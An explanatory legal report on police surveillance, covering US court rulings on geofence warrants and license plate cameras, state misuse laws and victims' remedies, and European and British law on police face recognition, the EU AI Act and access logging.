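After *Carpenter*, police could still argue that obtaining a short period of location data was not a search. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for phones on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his movements. Google had been recording users' locations every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

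The government argued that two hours of location data revealed far less than the 127 days in *Carpenter*. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that even two hours can expose deeply private activities, and that "where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The majority answered that Google's prompts did not explain how much the company collected, and that people carry smartphones to use what is on them.

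The vote was 6 to 3, but only four other justices joined Kagan's opinion. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He would treat location records as a person's own "papers and effects", which the amendment explicitly protects, even when a company holds them. His reasoning is harder to extend to street cameras, because a police photograph of a car is not the driver's own paper.

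Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the ruling would not change the outcome for Chatrie. Police had obtained a warrant, and courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. The majority left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

### Why the Norfolk judge ruled for the city

*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* was decided five months before *Chatrie*. Judge Mark Davis distinguished between the city's 176 cameras photographing every passing car and storing the pictures, and an officer searching the database for a particular car. He ruled that Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington could challenge the photographing because the cameras recorded them constantly, but not the searching, because no officer had ever looked them up outside the lawsuit.

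The city argued that the plaintiffs' claim failed at the outset because photographs nobody looks at reveal nothing about anyone's movements. Davis wrote that the city would win on that view, but he did not rest his ruling on it. He instead considered whether the stored pictures, if an officer searched them, could reveal the "whole" of a person's movements, the word used in *Carpenter*.

Davis concluded that it did not. Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day as Norfolk's cameras recorded for the plaintiffs. A phone also goes indoors with its owner, and the Baltimore planes had followed people on foot, but a plate reader cannot follow a driver who turns a corner or gets out of the car. Davis compared the Norfolk system to covering every picture the Baltimore planes had taken with a black sheet that had 75 holes, one for each cluster of cameras.

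The plaintiffs replied that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, as Baltimore's officers had done to identify people who appeared only as dots in the city's images. Davis called this a "jigsaw theory" and rejected it. Baltimore's images already showed a person's whole route, so officers needed other evidence only to learn who the person was, whereas Norfolk's officers would need it to reconstruct the route itself. The more police work that takes, the less the cameras can be said to have recorded. Davis also treated Virginia's 2025 law on plate readers as some evidence of what the public accepts.

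Davis limited his ruling to the network in front of him. If a city had a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next", he wrote, the result might resemble continuous GPS tracking of a car. In 2012 a majority of the Supreme Court's justices had suggested that long-term GPS tracking invades privacy. Davis wrote that surveillance by plate readers could become unconstitutional at some point, but "not today" in Norfolk. He said it was impossible to fix the number of cameras or sightings that would change his answer.

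His method depends heavily on which cameras a court counts. Norfolk's police could also see 43 privately owned Flock cameras inside the city, and they share data with other Virginia departments. If a resident commutes to a neighbouring city, cameras there record him too, and a Norfolk officer could find those sightings by searching the shared data. Counting only Norfolk's own cameras therefore understates what one search might return.

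### The Norfolk appeal

In *Opening Brief of Appellants*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), told the Fourth Circuit that *Carpenter* requires courts to weigh several factors rather than ask only whether a record is complete. They argue that Norfolk's cameras let police deduce intimate habits and reconstruct the past, and cost far less than having officers tail cars. They also argue from history that the Fourth Amendment's drafters would have called this kind of deliberate investigation a "search", and an unreasonable one because police suspect none of the drivers. Davis had found that precedent ruled out the historical argument, so it would probably succeed only if the Supreme Court accepted it.

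The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) summarises a supporting brief arguing that the database can link a plate to the car's owner, driver and associates, and that Virginia officers may still search data from other states. The Policing Project, which audited the Baltimore planes at that city's request, told the court that Davis had misjudged how the Baltimore and Norfolk systems differ. In the trial court, Norfolk had argued that its cameras photograph only what any passer-by can see, and the federal government had supported the city.

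The appeals court can also consider *Chatrie*, which Davis could not, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out. *Chatrie* weakens Davis's comparison of numbers, because Google's readings every two minutes come to about 60 in two hours, fewer than the 74 or so photographs of Schmidt's car that Norfolk would hold at any time. But Kagan was writing about phone data, which *Carpenter* had already brought under the Fourth Amendment. Norfolk can answer that pictures of cars on public roads have never been protected, and that a phone can show which house its owner is in.

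The court could also rule against the plaintiffs without deciding whether officers need a warrant. In *Carpenter*, Baltimore and *Chatrie*, the search happened when police obtained or opened the records, but nobody opened Schmidt's records. The appeal was still pending on October 8, 2026.

### Courts disagree after *Chatrie*

In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy near Tulsa, Oklahoma, searched two plate databases for a car driven by Melisa Kyle and found more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. The deputy had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search, although he had seen no violation at that point, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). Smalley (2026), in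 *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reports that he had seen the car change lanes without signalling. According to both accounts, the car's California plate prompted the database search.

On October 1 Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. Relying on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, she held that tracing a car's past through plate readers without a warrant could be unconstitutional. She reasoned that the beeper in *Knotts* had helped police follow one car, whereas plate-reader databases record every car all the time and let police look up any car's history on demand. She accepted that plate data is less complete than phone data.

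Hill considered a network covering many states and how easily police could use it, while Davis considered one city and how much its cameras missed. The number of sightings cannot explain their disagreement, because Kyle's car appeared about 50 times in a month and Schmidt's about 100 times in the same period in Norfolk alone. Hill's approach is closer to how officers search, since a single query can cover thousands of towns, but Davis's is closer to the wording of *Carpenter*.

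*Kyle* is a trial court ruling, so other judges need not follow it. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, note that a search returning less history might have been constitutional. Hill also found that the deputy illegally prolonged the traffic stop, so an appeals court might uphold her decision without ruling on the plate reader search.

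In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, declined to follow her in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that Flock gives only a snapshot of a car and that a court "may not speculate" about what the system may become, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Davis had quoted the same words from a 2024 ruling on Richmond's cameras.

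| Case | Trial court's result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Scholl*, Illinois | For the police | Appeal to the Seventh Circuit |
| *Sturdivant*, Ohio | For the police | Appeal to the Sixth Circuit |
| *Schmidt*, Virginia | For the city | Appeal to the Fourth Circuit |
| *Brownlee*, Texas | Driver convicted | Appeal to the Fifth Circuit |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma | For the driver | No decision on an appeal announced by October 7 |
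| Alabama case | For the police | Ruling dates from late November |

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), law professor Tokson sees recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. But Reason found that challenges had failed almost everywhere. The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a suit over San Jose's cameras. Most rulings so far favour the police, but most were issued before *Chatrie*. Appeals in four circuits also make it more likely that two of them will disagree, which often leads the Supreme Court to take a case.

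The San Jose suit relied on California's constitution, and a suit against Wichita relies on Kansas's, according to *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (Harper, 2026). State courts may read their own constitutions as more protective than the Fourth Amendment, and a state's residents would keep that protection even if the Supreme Court sided with the police.

Courts have been stricter about cameras that watch a home than about plate readers. Reason (2025) reported that the supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota have held that police need a warrant to point a video camera at a home for several months, because such surveillance reveals when residents and guests come and go. Both rulings came before *Chatrie*.

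The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Institute for Justice think *Chatrie* could also limit face recognition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock off*. Davis's reasoning gives them some support. He relied partly on a plate reader's inability to follow people after they leave their cars, but a city that ran face recognition on its street cameras would record them on foot, as Baltimore's planes did. Police could reply that *Carpenter* expressly left security cameras out of its ruling.

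### State laws on misuse

No federal law governs how police use license plate readers, so the rules depend on the state. Thirteen states require departments to audit officers' use, according to New York University's Policing Project, and at least eight have made misuse a crime, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026.

Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, lets police use the data only when they reasonably suspect a crime, are looking for a missing or endangered person, or receive certain hot list alerts. It also sets a 21-day retention period, requires audits and bars sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. The ACLU says many Virginia agencies have already broken the sharing ban.

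Georgia treats misuse of plate data as a "misdemeanor of a high and aggravated nature", which can bring up to 12 months in jail and a $5,000 fine. A misuse offence makes the improper search itself a crime, whereas a stalking charge generally requires proof of a pattern of behaviour that harassed or frightened someone. A victim who never knew about the searches could not have been frightened by them. Georgia's law is not especially severe, since prosecutors in Texas and Indiana have brought 100 or more felony charges in single cases, but it clearly applies to an officer who searched and told nobody.

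In Idaho, by contrast, the Jerome County sheriff who kept searching for his wife's car faced no charges. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, said misuse of plate readers was not a "standalone crime" there and that he was working with legislators to close the gap. Under a law like Georgia's, prosecutors would still have had to disprove the sheriff's claim that he was testing the system. But the purpose of his searches would have been the central issue, and a jury might have doubted that he needed to search for his wife's car hundreds of times to test the system.

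The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, covers people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, not people who misuse access they already have. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling 6 to 3 that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the act when he looked up a license plate in a state database for money. Most of the officers accused of misusing plate readers had working logins, so the act would generally not cover them.

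Officers also face very different consequences for similar conduct. The officer fired in Niceville, Florida, pleaded no contest to charges that included stalking and battery, and received probation. The Wisconsin deputy who searched a colleague's plate 16 times in one day lost his job but has not been charged. His victim told reporters that this made it harder for her to move on.

### State laws on biometric data

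State biometric laws cover cameras that recognise faces, but mostly privately operated ones. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate one. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. When Ring introduced Familiar Faces, its feature for recognising visitors, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

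The Illinois act exempts state and local governments and their contractors, so it gives little help against a police officer. It covers faces, fingerprints, voices, hands and eyes, but not license plates or clothing, so a system that follows a woman across cameras by her coat and build would probably fall outside it. Some states regulate police use directly. Montana, for example, has generally required a warrant for police face recognition searches since 2023.

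### What a victim can do

A restraining order is the quickest remedy, but a victim needs evidence to get one. The woman the Georgia chief tracked could not show that the tracking was still happening. By contrast, a Wisconsin woman's petition could cite Flock data showing that her former partner, an officer, had searched her plate and her partner's 179 times.

Getting such logs is hard because a public records request may fail. A court can order a department to hand over its internal log during a lawsuit, but a victim needs facts before she can sue. Another police force can help, as in the Menasha case, where an investigator from a different department sought Flock's search records.

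Section 1983 of the federal civil rights law lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A stalking victim would not face the problem that stopped the Norfolk plaintiffs from challenging searches, because an officer really did look her up. She would still face three obstacles:

- The officer can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless existing law clearly forbade what they did. With courts split over plate searches, he can argue that it did not. A Fourth Circuit ruling against Norfolk would weaken that defence in its states, at least for later searches.
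- The law covers only conduct "under color of" official authority, and a department may say the officer was acting as a private person. Using a police login is good evidence that he was not.
- To win damages from the city, she must usually show that its own policy or custom caused the violation. A department that never checked its logs despite warnings would be easier to sue than one that audited them.

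The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 also lets people sue anyone who obtains their details from state motor vehicle records for an improper purpose, with damages of at least $2,500. Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer in Minnesota, used it after more than 100 officers had looked up her driving licence record, and won about $1 million in settlements. However, a camera's record of a car does not come from state motor vehicle records, so a stalker who searched only the camera database might not be liable under the act.

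In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota ruled that the act's four-year limit starts when the officer runs the lookup, not when the driver finds out. A driver in that court's region can therefore lose the right to sue before learning of the lookup.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered limits on surveillance for years but has not passed a general law on plate readers or police face recognition. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying location data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020, would bar federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress authorised it, and would withhold some grants from states that did not adopt similar limits.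 Neither chamber has voted on it.

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

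## European and British law on identifying people by camera

An American judge first asks whether the police carried out a search, and if they did not, the Fourth Amendment does not limit them. The European Court of Human Rights more readily accepts that a government has interfered with someone's private life, and then asks the government to justify the interference. The court hears cases against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Britain has left the EU but remains in the Council, so its police have to meet the same test.

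### The human rights test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A public authority may interfere with them only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", pursues an aim listed in the article, such as public safety or preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The law must be public and clear enough to stop officials from acting arbitrarily. Interference is necessary if it meets a pressing social need and goes no further than that need justifies.

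Britain lost the case brought by Geoffrey Peck because a council's release of CCTV pictures of him was not judged necessary. In 1995 Peck, who had depression, cut his wrists on a street in Brentwood, Essex. A council camera filmed him moments later, according to 5RB's *Peck v United Kingdom*, a barristers' summary of the case, and the police saved his life. The council then released pictures of him to the media. They appeared in local newspapers and on national television, and family and friends told him they had seen the pictures, according to the Council of Europe's *Peck v. the United Kingdom*.

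The council had wanted to show the public the benefits of CCTV. In 2003 the court ruled that this did not justify the disclosure, Press Gazette reported. The Committee of Ministers' *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)177* (2011) notes that the council had neither obtained Peck's consent nor masked his identity. The court also found that British law had given him no effective remedy. The council had installed the camera to prevent crime and then repurposed its pictures for publicity.

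The European Court of Human Rights also found that Russia's use of face recognition against Nikolay Glukhin was not necessary in a democratic society. In 2019 Glukhin stood alone in the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. According to a summary of *Glukhin v. Russia*, police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro several days later. He said they had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and then used it on live footage to find him.

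Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition on him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) accepted his account anyway. It saw no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him, and the Russian government had not explicitly denied using the technology. The court strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but it based its ruling on the lack of any pressing social need to identify a peaceful protester with face recognition.

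Cocito (2024) reads the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* as calling face recognition highly intrusive without ruling it out. On this reading, police may use it under detailed rules and strong safeguards, and live use needs stronger safeguards than later searches.

### The British court cases

In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a case against South Wales Police over their use of live face recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required".

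Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible because the software deleted his data almost at once and no officer saw it. They did not think that scanning many other people too made the effect more serious. Critics of mass scanning reject that reasoning, since a system that affects each passer-by slightly can still change how freely people across a city move and protest.

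The next big case concerned the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. In February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was wanted by a court. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He later accepted a settlement over the stop. He and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, went on to challenge the new policy the force adopted in September 2024.

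The policy allows live face recognition in crime hotspots, at some large events and critical infrastructure, and in places where missing people are likely to be or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will turn up. An officer must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must refuse if the use would be disproportionate. Officers keep logs of each operation. The software immediately deletes the face data of anyone it does not match, and the force normally deletes its watchlists within 24 hours.

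In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey dismissed the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They held that the rules on purpose, people and place, together with the duty to weigh proportionality, prevented arbitrary decisions.

The claimants' expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, calculated that the hotspot rule would let the force place cameras in 85 percent of its area, which he later reduced to 62 percent. A hotspot is a hexagon 400 metres across where the crime rate or its rise is in the top quarter for that part of London, and officers may also put cameras on approaches up to about 300 metres away. The judges refused to admit this evidence because a rule can be broad and still clear. That is a fair answer to the claimants' question, but they did not raise proportionality, which concerns how much scanning is too much.

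Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The ruling does not settle whether scanning London's crowds is justified, and it does not cover covert operations. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling this speculation, although the force had recently installed some in Croydon, south London. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

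The policy requires a written application and a separate authorising officer, which makes it hard for one officer to add a former girlfriend to a watchlist unnoticed. But it lets the police look for missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime. A violent husband could report his wife missing after she fled. The alert would go to the police, so her safety would depend on what they told him.

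### London's figures and the planned law

The force's false alerts have become much rarer. From January to 10 September 2024, the software raised one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 percent of all alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases the police had no contact with the person flagged.

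One likely reason is that the force raised the minimum score for a match from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. The judgment gives no figure for how many more wanted people the software misses as a result. The rate of false matches also rises with the length of the watchlist. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a government laboratory, it was one in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list and one in 6,000 with 10,000. London's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names.

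During a six-month trial in Croydon, cameras on street furniture such as lampposts scanned more than 470,000 passers-by and led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 faces, but the figure does not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot "keep pace with criminals through technology", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The force planned to switch on permanent cameras in Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

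No British statute specifically governs police use of face recognition. Police rely on their general duty to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection law and their own policies. In July 2025 the government promised a law, and it consulted on it from December 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 it said the rules would form part of a Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

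The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the UK government's 4 November response to the consultation, which promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would apply in England and Wales and that businesses would get a separate code. The commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras supported the plan but asked for more detail on safeguards. A watchdog would do more against insider abuse if it could read access logs without asking the force first.

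### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and Article 5 bans some uses. One banned use is live biometric identification by police in public places, which covers face recognition and could also cover gait recognition. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

Police may depart from the ban only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

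- to find particular victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they can start at once but must apply within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the data if refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

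These limits would rule out much of what London does. The Metropolitan Police may build watchlists around theft, property damage and immigration offences, and theft by itself is not on the EU's list. An EU police force could not lawfully scan a crowd for people whose only offence was attending a banned march, although Hungary's law envisages this. It also could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, because identification after a short delay counts as live under the act.

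The ban does not cover searches of older footage. Article 26 will require police to get approval to search footage for a suspect or convicted person, no later than 48 hours after they start. They will not need approval to identify an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. Police could therefore identify a robber from footage of the robbery without approval, but would need it to track a named suspect through months of footage. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

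Article 14 will require at least two trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects people like Thompson from mistaken identity. It does much less against a stalker, because the reviewers check whether the software found the right person, and in the stalker's case it did. Countries may also exempt police where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Under Article 12, face recognition systems will have to log automatically when each use starts and ends, which database was searched, the images that produced a match, and who checked the result. The article does not require the log to include the reason for a search. It also does not require the system to keep the image from a search that found no match, so the log might not show who a stalker tried and failed to find.

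Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the act took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those police use, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
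|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Ban on live identification by police, its exceptions and prior approval | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Confirmation by two people | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Approval for searches of older footage | 2 December 2027 |

High-risk systems already in use may have longer to comply, because the EU's AI Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring them into line. Until the new duties apply, searches of older footage fall under national law and the EU's police data directive, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

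The AI Act's rules on biometric identification do not cover license plate readers, because a plate is not part of a person's body or behaviour. An officer in the EU who used plate readers to track his ex-wife's car would not break those rules.

### Who looked, when and why

The directive, which countries had to write into national law by May 2018, covers number plate records and most other personal data that police hold. Article 25 requires automated police systems to log each time someone consults or discloses data. The log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who consulted the data and who received it. Countries could give some older systems until May 2023 to comply, and in exceptional cases until May 2026.

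Britain copied this rule into section 62 of its Data Protection Act 2018 while it was still in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then removed the duty to log a justification. The log must still show the date and time and, as far as possible, the person's identity.

| Rule | Who looked | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU police data directive, Article 25 | As far as possible | Yes | Yes |
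| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Only who checked the match | Yes | No |
| Britain before the 2025 act | As far as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Britain after the 2025 act | As far as possible | Yes | No |

The government argued that an officer who misuses data is unlikely to enter an honest reason, and that software cannot fill in the reason automatically. When it introduced the bill in October 2024, it said dropping manual logging would save 1.5 million police hours a year. That is about ten hours for each of the roughly 147,000 officers in England and Wales.

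False reasons are more useful as evidence than the argument implies. In Kentucky, for example, investigators could check the officer's claim that his ex-girlfriend was part of a drug investigation. If he hadn't had to state a reason, they would have had to ask him for one later, when he had had time to prepare it. The saving is large enough to take seriously, and a rule requiring only a case number would keep most of the evidence at a lower cost.

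British police forces can still require reasons for searches under their own rules. The national license plate system requires them, according to the police's privacy assessment. But a force can now drop such a rule without breaking the logging law.

### Punishing insiders

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, British prosecutors can charge an officer who looks someone up for private reasons with unauthorised access, which carries up to two years in prison. This was once in doubt, because in 1997 the High Court cleared two police officers who had asked for details of cars belonging to the new partner of one officer's ex-wife. Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, criticised that reasoning and held that permission to see some data on a system does not extend to other data of the same kind. The US Supreme Court has read the American hacking law more narrowly.

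Convictions appear to be rare compared with misuse. In its 2016 report *Safe in Police Hands?*, Big Brother Watch used freedom of information requests to count 2,315 data breaches by British police staff between June 2011 and December 2015. In more than 800 cases, staff had accessed personal information without a policing purpose. Of all the breaches, 1,283 led to no formal discipline, 297 to a resignation or dismissal, and 70 (about 3 percent) to a criminal conviction or caution. The figures include careless mistakes as well as deliberate snooping and cover police data of every kind, so they don't show how often staff misused cameras.

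German data protection regulators can fine individual police officers who use official data for private purposes. In 2019 the regulator in Baden-Württemberg fined an officer €1,400. He had used his official login to look up the license plate of a woman he barely knew, obtained her phone numbers through a second official query, and called her. Public bodies there are generally exempt from such fines, but the regulator held that the exemption did not protect him because he had acted for private reasons. In an American civil rights lawsuit, having acted for private reasons can help an officer's defence.

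In February 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because staff had used Clearview AI's face search several times without authorisation. The regulator also ordered the authority to train its staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to tell the people whose data it had sent to Clearview.

Fining a police force gives its managers a reason to check their logs, but taxpayers pay the fine. A €1,400 fine is some penalty for an officer, but a small one compared with losing his job. These cases show what regulators can do, but how often they do it is unclear because Europe has no equivalent of the Institute for Justice's list of American cases.

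### The national security exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The police data directive also excludes national security, because it does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law. Critics object that neither law covers the gravest uses. A government that wants to identify protesters can call them a threat to the state, and an intelligence agency can use cameras in ways that would be illegal for the police. In Britain, the 2025 act gave police forces a wider national security exemption from data protection duties.

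Defenders of the AI Act's national security exemption argue that the EU treaties leave national security to each country, so the EU had little power to regulate it. They also consider the exemption narrow, because the Act applies as soon as an agency uses the same system for ordinary policing, even temporarily. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. Article 8 lists national security as an aim that can justify interference with private life, so governments must still show that the interference has a clear basis in law and is really needed. In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian intelligence service's secret files on a man's private life violated Article 8, because the law set no limits on what the service could record, about whom, or for how long.

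The Convention covers intelligence agencies, but it gives weak protection to the people they watch. People can complain only if they know or suspect that an agency identified them, and an agency has more reason than a police force to keep that secret. Courts are also slow. Peck's judgment came more than seven years after the camera filmed him, and Glukhin's came after almost four.
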